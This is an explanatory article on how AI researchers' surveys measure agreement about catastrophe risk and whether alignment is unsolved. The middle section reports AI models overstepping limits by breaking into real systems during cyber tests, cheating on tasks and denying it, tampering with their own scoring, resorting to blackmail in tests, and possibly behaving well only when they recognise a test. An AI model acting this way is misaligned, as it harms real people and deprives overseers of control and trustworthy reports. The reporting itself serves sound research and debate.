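# What AI researchers agree on despite their split over AI catastrophe

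## How do AI researchers differ on catastrophe, and how is their agreement measured?

AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, meaning a very large harm, up to human extinction. Some think a catastrophe is almost certain, others think it is close to impossible, and many put the chance at 5% or 10%. By many accounts, people on both sides still agree that the chance is not negligible, that nobody yet knows how to make future systems reliably do what people intend, that AI is advancing quickly, and that companies release it faster than anyone can test it. Much of the evidence for how many researchers accept each of these claims, and how strongly, comes from a handful of surveys.

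Whether AI researchers agree matters in practice because most people cannot judge the technical evidence themselves. They can defer to experts on whether a vaccine is safe, but not on the overall risk from AI, because the experts have no shared view of it. If researchers agree on narrower claims, people might be able to defer to them on those instead.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad paths to disaster. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use powerful AI for bad ends, such as making a biological weapon. In the second, people lose control of the AI itself. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment risk is the risk that a system causes harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. A misused system may be perfectly aligned with a user who intends harm. Many researchers expect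 both dangers to grow with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines it as AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

### The spread of estimates

Researchers often state their view as a "p(doom)", an informal personal probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is at the high end, with an estimate of 99% according to Field and 99.99% according to Scribner. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning and the founder of AMI Labs, is at the low end. Field describes his figure as effectively zero, and Scribner quotes him calling the outcome "a lot less likely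 than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, gave 10% to 20% in August 2026 and added that anybody who offers such numbers is making a wild guess. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%.

Researchers gave more estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon of Anthropic warned publicly about extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not jointly slow down. These figures are not directly comparable because they do not share a time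 period and Williams's estimate is conditional. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Formal studies differ in the same way over how bad a catastrophe has to be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a chance above 10% of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was on the order of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The estimates are therefore less alarming than they first seem beside Hinton's figure.

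People who work on AI safety also disagree with one another. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety work, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question did not name AI as the cause, so the figures may include some risk from other sources.

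That 25% does not represent the opinion of AI researchers as a whole, because people who find AI catastrophe implausible seldom make a career of preventing it and would be unlikely guests at such a meeting. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos arguing for those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser accepted the first point as fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had less effect than the critic supposed.

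*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much survey results can depend on who responds. The study asked people arriving at a public event at Harvard an adapted version of a question about extinction or severe disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The researchers' median estimate was 5%, while the audience's median fell in the 40% to 60% band. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but the paper also cites altered wording, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

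### Three larger surveys

The 5% comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 5 and 24 October 2023, they collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They wrote to every author they could reach, around 20,000 people, and 15% took part. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" instead of AGI, the term used in other surveys, and defined it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

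Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different topics and to different wordings of the same question. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, and nearly all also gave a probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example. Random assignment lets the researchers see how much answers depend on phrasing, which is sometimes a lot. Respondents who were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible gave a date about 17 years away. Others estimated the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away.

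Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the results may overrepresent those who were alarmed about AI. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering payment and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Its *FAQ* on the method looks separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no strong reason to seek out the survey. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%.

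That check cannot detect sceptics who refused to take part. One of them was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined because of the survey's framing, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll in which such refusals might make up a tenth of non-respondents, but doubts that the share is so high. Suppose the share is a tenth, all of these people would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the extinction answers AI Impacts received, which it reports is still 5%. The median therefore looks fairly robust as a measure of what these researchers would say, though Grace and colleagues doubt that the researchers have any skill at forecasting such things.

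The answers are also getting old. The survey took place two years before the paper came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), but they had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

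In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) object to asking researchers for probabilities of catastrophe at all. They argue that the practice treats respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and that it hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They instead asked researchers whether they agreed with various statements, had them choose from lists of benefits and harms, and asked one open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" One team member sorted a tenth of the answers into provisional categories, the team revised these, and they then coded all 3,718 answers by hand.

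They surveyed a broader population than AI Impacts did. It consisted of authors who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing to a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024, including scientists who only apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They invited 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

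O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 after excluding those who had not ticked the consent box. That is about 4.3% of the people invited, so AI Impacts gives the UCL rate as 4%. Comparing this with AI Impacts' own 15% is a little unfair to the UCL survey, because the 15% includes some people who dropped out along the way. The rates for finished questionnaires alone are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. AI Impacts also points out that the UCL team reports no attempt to measure whether non-respondents differ from respondents. The UCL survey is therefore the weaker guide to exact percentages despite being larger, though its open question gives information that a list of probabilities could not.

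The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the third survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025 the institute has asked the same people new questions each month, and it plans to continue for three years. The panel has about 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The questions also go to 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the American public. More than half of the experts are economists or policy specialists, so "experts" in a LEAP result includes more than AI researchers.

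Because the institute chose its experts, whom it picked matters more than a response rate would. The design has two advantages over a single mass mailing. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and most questions concern observable events, so the institute can later score who was right. The first three waves covered technical progress, science, and adoption and social impact, with little about catastrophe. One of their questions also shows how easily a survey result can be misreported. The institute asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, judge that AI had progressed rapidly. It first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected this after readers objected.

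### What "experts agree" can mean

"Most experts agree" can refer to any of four findings. Most experts may accept a statement, such as that AI could cause a catastrophe. They may put the probability of an event above some threshold. They may rank a concern high relative to others. Or they may support an action, such as more spending on safety research, whatever their reasons.

In a hypothetical group of ten AI researchers, eight put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 5%, and two put it at zero. When asked what worries them most about AI, six say disinformation and four say lost jobs, because they regard these harms as nearly certain and already under way. Seven say governments should not halt AI development. A journalist could truthfully report that most of these researchers see at least a 5% chance of extinction, or that none of them names extinction as their chief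 worry. If the journalist instead used a threshold of 10%, the same answers would show that no researcher meets it.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability of an AI catastrophe and found a median of 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for their single greatest worry, and 3% named existential risk. The same researcher could put the probability at 5% and still worry more about something else, so the two results are compatible, even though people quote them against each other.

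Levels of agreement can differ even when both questions take the same form. Field surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he wrote to. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the group must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a person can believe that public debate inflates a danger and still want specialists to work on it.

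## Do most researchers think the chance of catastrophe is too large to ignore?

In 2023 a small majority of AI researchers gave AI at least a 5% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction, which suggests that most of them think the risk is too large to ignore. But the majority disappears at a slightly higher threshold, and other groups of experts and forecasters have given much lower estimates.

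### How the majority shrinks

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. Since the median was exactly 5%, no more than half of respondents can have answered higher, so the 58% majority depends on people who answered exactly 5%.

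In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Experience made some difference. Among researchers with 20 or more years in their field, 48% gave it at least 5%, compared with 56% of those with at least 10,000 citations.

The survey's three extinction questions asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

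| What the question asked about | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

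The answers are not fully consistent, and wording alone can apparently change them by a factor of about two. Extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one form of it, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The first row has the lowest mean even though "extremely bad" seems to be the broadest category, perhaps because respondents had to make their five probabilities there add up to 100%.

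Researchers' estimates also vary widely around the medians. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question about AI advances and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models. Their median was also 10%, but the middle 90% ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. A person who consults several chatbots could easily conclude, wrongly, that researchers agree.

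### Lower estimates from other groups

Researchers who work on language were more sceptical in 2022. Michael and colleagues asked people who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The survey received 327 responses, from about 5% of its target population.

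A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so more people should accept this statement than one about extinction. The survey's date does not explain the low figure either, since 48% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The word "plausible" may explain some of it, because the question attached no number to the word, and a researcher who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably answer either way. The statement also covers only decisions that AI systems make, so it seems to leave out a person using AI to design a pathogen.

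The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, produced even lower estimates. Specialists and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave 2%, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The 95% confidence interval for the median was 0.49% to 10% for AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters, so the eightfold gap between the two groups is only approximate.

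The tournament's forecasts differ from the AI Impacts results partly because the two defined the outcome differently. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and disempowerment did not count. Forecasts were much higher for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years than for extinction. AI experts gave such a catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100, and superforecasters gave it about 2%.

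The superforecasters also expected AI to develop slowly. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation), they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that transforms the world as much as that would. When the organisers asked them to assume AGI by then, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction. Some of their disagreement with the AI experts was therefore about the speed of progress rather than the danger of advanced AI. The forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 13% looks low after the progress since then, so the 0.38% is a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

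The ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, separates the speed of AI progress from its danger. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability, under each scenario, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years:

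| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Most LEAP experts are not AI researchers, but their 10% for the rapid scenario is close to the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave for the same outcome four years earlier. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow that large, since some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first.

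Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. So even when experts assume a decade of slow progress, they rank AI among the larger threats of the century.

### When a risk is small enough to ignore

Whether someone can ignore a 0.38% risk depends on what it would cost to reduce it. A precaution is worth its cost C if

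p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the share of that probability that the precaution removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

Suppose a government values each of the world's roughly 8 billion lives at $1 million and ignores future generations, so that L is $8,000 trillion. A precaution that removes one hundredth of the risk is then worth up to $4 trillion if p is 5%, and up to $304 billion if p is 0.38%. People with either estimate would pay for a $10 billion research programme that achieved this reduction, since it is worth its cost at any probability above 1 in 8,000. They would disagree only if the precaution cost between $304 billion and $4 trillion.

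The mean of the researchers' answers matters more than the median for this calculation. The value of a precaution is proportional to p, so a government that considers each researcher equally likely to be right should average their probabilities. The mean answer to the general extinction question is 16.2%, which justifies more than three times as much spending as the median does. However, a few very high answers raise the mean substantially, and a government that distrusts the people who gave them will want a lower figure.

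People can agree on p and still disagree about policy because they disagree about r. A precaution that doesn't work has no benefit, however high the risk, and one that lets less careful companies take the lead could make r negative. C also includes any benefits that a precaution delays. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the mean probability of an "extremely good" outcome was 23%, compared with 9% for an extremely bad one. An optimist might therefore fund safety research but oppose a pause in development. The choice of L is also a problem, because anyone who counts all future generations can make it so large that hardly any probability is small enough to ignore. The formula then justifies nearly every precaution that might work.

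MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the Delphi study, argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable" and require action. It points to aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where binding standards, enforcement and liability push companies to keep risks low. The study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, so estimates of extinction risk can't be compared directly with the 10% figure.

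One way to compare these estimates is by expected deaths. The Delphi figure, a 10% chance of a million deaths over five years, works out at about 20,000 expected deaths a year. AI Impacts' 5% chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century, is about 40 times less likely in any one year but would kill 8,000 times as many people, which gives roughly 4 million expected deaths a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 300,000. By this measure, a regulator who finds the Delphi figure intolerable should find both extinction estimates worse. The comparison assumes that the estimates are meaningful, and it treats AI Impacts' 5% as if it were all extinction, though the question also covered disempowerment.

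### Whether the estimates can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Their argument has considerable merit. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have no past rate to base an estimate on, and nobody will be able to score the forecasts in time to learn whose judgement to trust.

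Thomas Dietterich made a more specific complaint about the AI Impacts survey, telling Scientific American that many of its questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher expects, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the question on long-run outcomes, but not of the three extinction questions, which make no such assumption and had medians at least as high. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, which would be surprising if many had found the questions loaded.

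Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and noted that the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers. He would rather fund research into each risk. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. These criticisms are harder to answer. AI Impacts itself says it is unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave.

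There is also some evidence that people's answers to such questions depend on the format. In a study by the tournament's organisers, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower under one format than under another. Those who gave the lower estimates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers are as suggestible, we may learn little from a median of 5%.

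AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million, and felt obliged to give a whole percentage, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This deals with rounding, but many respondents may have had no settled estimate and based their number on how the question was asked. AI Impacts also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give somewhat higher answers than the rest. This is weak evidence because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think a lot about AI risk because they are already worried. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though AI changed enormously over that period. That could reflect a stable judgement, or 5% could be the number people choose when they mean "unlikely, but possible". Asking AI researchers the question in both formats would help to settle this.

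AI Impacts doubts that the forecasts are accurate but defends asking for them. It says people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the survey shows this to be false. It also argues that every policy rests on some guess about the future, even a policy of doing nothing, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. These arguments seem reasonable, and the survey is good evidence that most researchers are unwilling to dismiss the risk, though it doesn't help much in choosing between a budget of $304 billion and one of $4 trillion.

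### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have definite evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. Only two sides are definitely not stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents the three sides you haven't seen.

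Lohn represents an expert's view of catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C / (C + N). An expert who says 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], a well-informed judgement that catastrophe is rather unlikely, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means the expert knows almost nothing. The probability is the same in both cases, but the plausibility is 0.25 in the first and 0.997 in the second.

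This could change how we read the dispute between the tournament's AI experts and its superforecasters. Suppose the AI experts' 3% stands for [0.003, 0.097, 0.9] and the superforecasters' 0.38% stands for [0.003, 0.786, 0.211]. Both groups would then see equally strong evidence that AI will cause extinction, but they would disagree about how strong the evidence against it is and how much anyone knows. These numbers are invented, since nobody asked the forecasters to break their estimates into these parts. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

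It is less clear how to combine the answers. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32, because both experts add only evidence for it. If each expert is instead certain of no catastrophe for the rest, the combined belief falls to 0.042 under one standard rule and 0.03 under another. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule matters and that some cases lead to paradoxes. He also grants that experts have had less practice estimating belief and plausibility than probability, and may be worse at it.

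The method also gives no single value to use for p in the spending formula. If we treat a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997 as limits on the probability, the precaution in the earlier example could be worth anything from $80 billion to nearly $80 trillion. Lohn warns that treating them as limits is not always legitimate. He expects high plausibility figures to push governments towards stronger action, but that depends on experts admitting to a great deal of ignorance. The 64% of language researchers who rejected the word "plausible" in 2022 may have been unwilling to admit that much, if they understood the word as he does.

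## Do researchers agree that the alignment of future AI systems is unsolved?

Most AI researchers probably agree that alignment is unsolved, but people use that phrase for three different claims. The weakest is that today's systems do not reliably do what their developers intend. Almost everyone accepts this, including the companies that build them. A stronger claim is that nobody has shown that any method will align systems more capable than people. Official reviews and most researchers seem to accept that too, though some researchers expect existing methods to keep working. The strongest claim is that nobody may ever solve the problem. A few prominent people defend it, but there is little sign that most researchers agree.

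### Today's systems

The AI developer Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that "our models are not perfectly aligned". A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were part of a simulation.

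By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its mind. It now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. When investigators replayed parts of that test with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model more readily acknowledged possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

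The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a separate incident in July, during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found no real-world harm, but concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that alignment failures had contributed to the incident. It counts respecting the limits people have set as part of alignment.

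Models from more than one company show these failures. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar but weaker results in models from other developers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute had tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

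Some of the evidence is more reassuring. Cybersecurity tests reward persistence, and the testers had switched off safeguards present in the public versions, so Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, had minimal impact. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instance of it. But a system that behaves well nearly all the time can still be unreliable, so these results don't contradict the claim that today's systems are not reliably aligned.

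### Systems more capable than people

Developers align current models largely by having people, or other AI models, judge their behaviour, then training them to do more of what the judges approve of. This works only as far as the judges can tell good behaviour from bad. A person who cannot follow a long proof or a million lines of code may reward work that only looks right. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to supervise AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors, which they call "scalable oversight".

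No one can test an alignment method on AI systems that do not exist yet, so the claim that no method is known to work for them is true almost by default. People can accept it while expecting very different outcomes. The teams behind two opposed forecasts, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, have jointly called alignment unsolved.

The best survey evidence on how seriously researchers take the problem comes from three questions about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell argued in 2014 that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a hospital might ask a system to shorten its waiting list, and the system might do it by rejecting patients. A more capable system would find more ways to satisfy the literal request, including ways its designers had not thought to forbid.

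In 2023, Grace and colleagues showed respondents a summary of the argument. Of those who answered, 41% called the problem it described very important, and a further 13% placed it among the most important in the field. On difficulty, 36% rated it harder than other problems in AI and 21% rated it much harder. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Ratings of its importance, difficulty and urgency had all risen since 2016.

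These answers are good evidence that most researchers do not consider the problem trivial or imaginary. They are weaker evidence that researchers consider it unsolved, because Grace and colleagues asked only how it compares with other problems in AI, many of which were also unsolved. The answer about working on it now may partly reflect expectations about timing, since the same survey's combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. A researcher who expected to have more than 20 years could reasonably work on something else first. A researcher might also have thought that nobody could make much progress on the problem until there were more advanced systems to study.

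Official reviews treat alignment as an open problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities how to specify what a system is for, how to verify that it works as specified, and how to assess the risk of losing control of it. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries produced the most comprehensive review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of that report, current techniques make AI agents fail less often, but still too often for high-stakes uses.

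The contributors to that review include Hinton and Russell, who worry about extinction, and Narayanan, Kapoor and Dietterich, who either doubt that anyone can usefully estimate its probability or object to how surveys have tried. Contributors to a report this size need not endorse every sentence, but such a mixed group would have found it hard to publish a finding that only one camp believed.

### Whether the problem has a solution

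Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, believes that people cannot indefinitely control a system much more intelligent than themselves. One version of this view relies on the computer science result that no general procedure can correctly determine how every program will behave. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to AI and concluded that no procedure could decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

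The mathematics is sound, but the practical conclusion is doubtful. Engineers need one system that they have good reason to trust, not a procedure that works for every possible program, and they can choose a design that makes checking easier. Programmers already prove facts about particular programs despite the theorem. The theorem does not settle whether anyone can do this for something as complicated as a large neural network.

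Grace and colleagues asked how hard Russell's problem is but not whether anyone could solve it. The 21% who called it "much harder" than other problems in AI may include some who think it impossible, though most people would expect a "much harder" problem to have a solution. So there is no good estimate of how many researchers agree with Yampolskiy.

### The case that alignment will prove tractable

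Yann LeCun could agree that no existing method will align future AI systems and still see little cause for alarm. He has argued that language models of the current kind cannot be made reliably controllable and will not lead to human-level AI. He proposes instead a design in which a system plans its actions by optimising an objective within built-in guardrails. He expects engineers to make such systems safe by gradual refinement, as they did with jet engines.

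The comparison with jet engines is reasonable if the early failures are small. Engineers learned a great deal from engines that broke, but nobody would get a second attempt after an irreversible AI failure. Russell's argument also applies to the guardrails, since people have to write them just like any other instruction.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, defended existing methods more directly in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*. They pointed out that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, and copy and rerun the network as often as they like. Nobody has that kind of access to an employee or a guard dog. They also argued that human values are fairly simple, since children learn them. In their view, a model trained on human writing will absorb those values long before it is capable enough to resist correction. They put the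 chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

Some of Anthropic's experiments support their optimism. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was prone to break out of its test environment, attack outside systems and tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models misbehaved less. If defects in training cause much of the misbehaviour, developers can look for them and remove them. Anthropic also found that adding alignment training made models less prone to the biased reasoning behind the July incidents, and it reports substantial progress against the blackmail that earlier models had resorted to in test scenarios.

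Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the most serious incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were willing to do so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They may be better aligned, or only better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about which explanation is right.

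The findings of Järviniemi and colleagues pose a problem for Belrose and Pope's argument about simple values. When asked, Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people, so it had evidently learned something about harm, but it frequently attacked anyway. A model can know what people value without acting on it, and the argument depends on models doing both.

Other critics think that alignment is the wrong focus. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that whether a model's output is safe depends on who is using it and for what. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so work on the model alone cannot prevent the fraud. They would put more of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. One researcher in Field's survey made a more political objection, that the pressing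 risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Neither objection implies that anyone has solved alignment.

### Whether the unconcerned are unfamiliar with the arguments

Field suggests that some researchers are unconcerned because they do not know the literature on AI safety. He asked respondents about several of its concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to sell shoes could both achieve more with extra money and computing power, and neither could achieve anything after being switched off. Both would therefore have a reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave them those goals.

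According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves 16% who knew a little. Respondents were more familiar with the alignment problem, which 47% knew well or fairly well. More than three-quarters thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most respondents evidently held this view without knowing instrumental convergence well.

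Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

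Even this weak relationship may be largely due to how Field recruited his respondents. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn connections. He also wrote to safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, and they account for most of the safety researchers in the sample. Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents and averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

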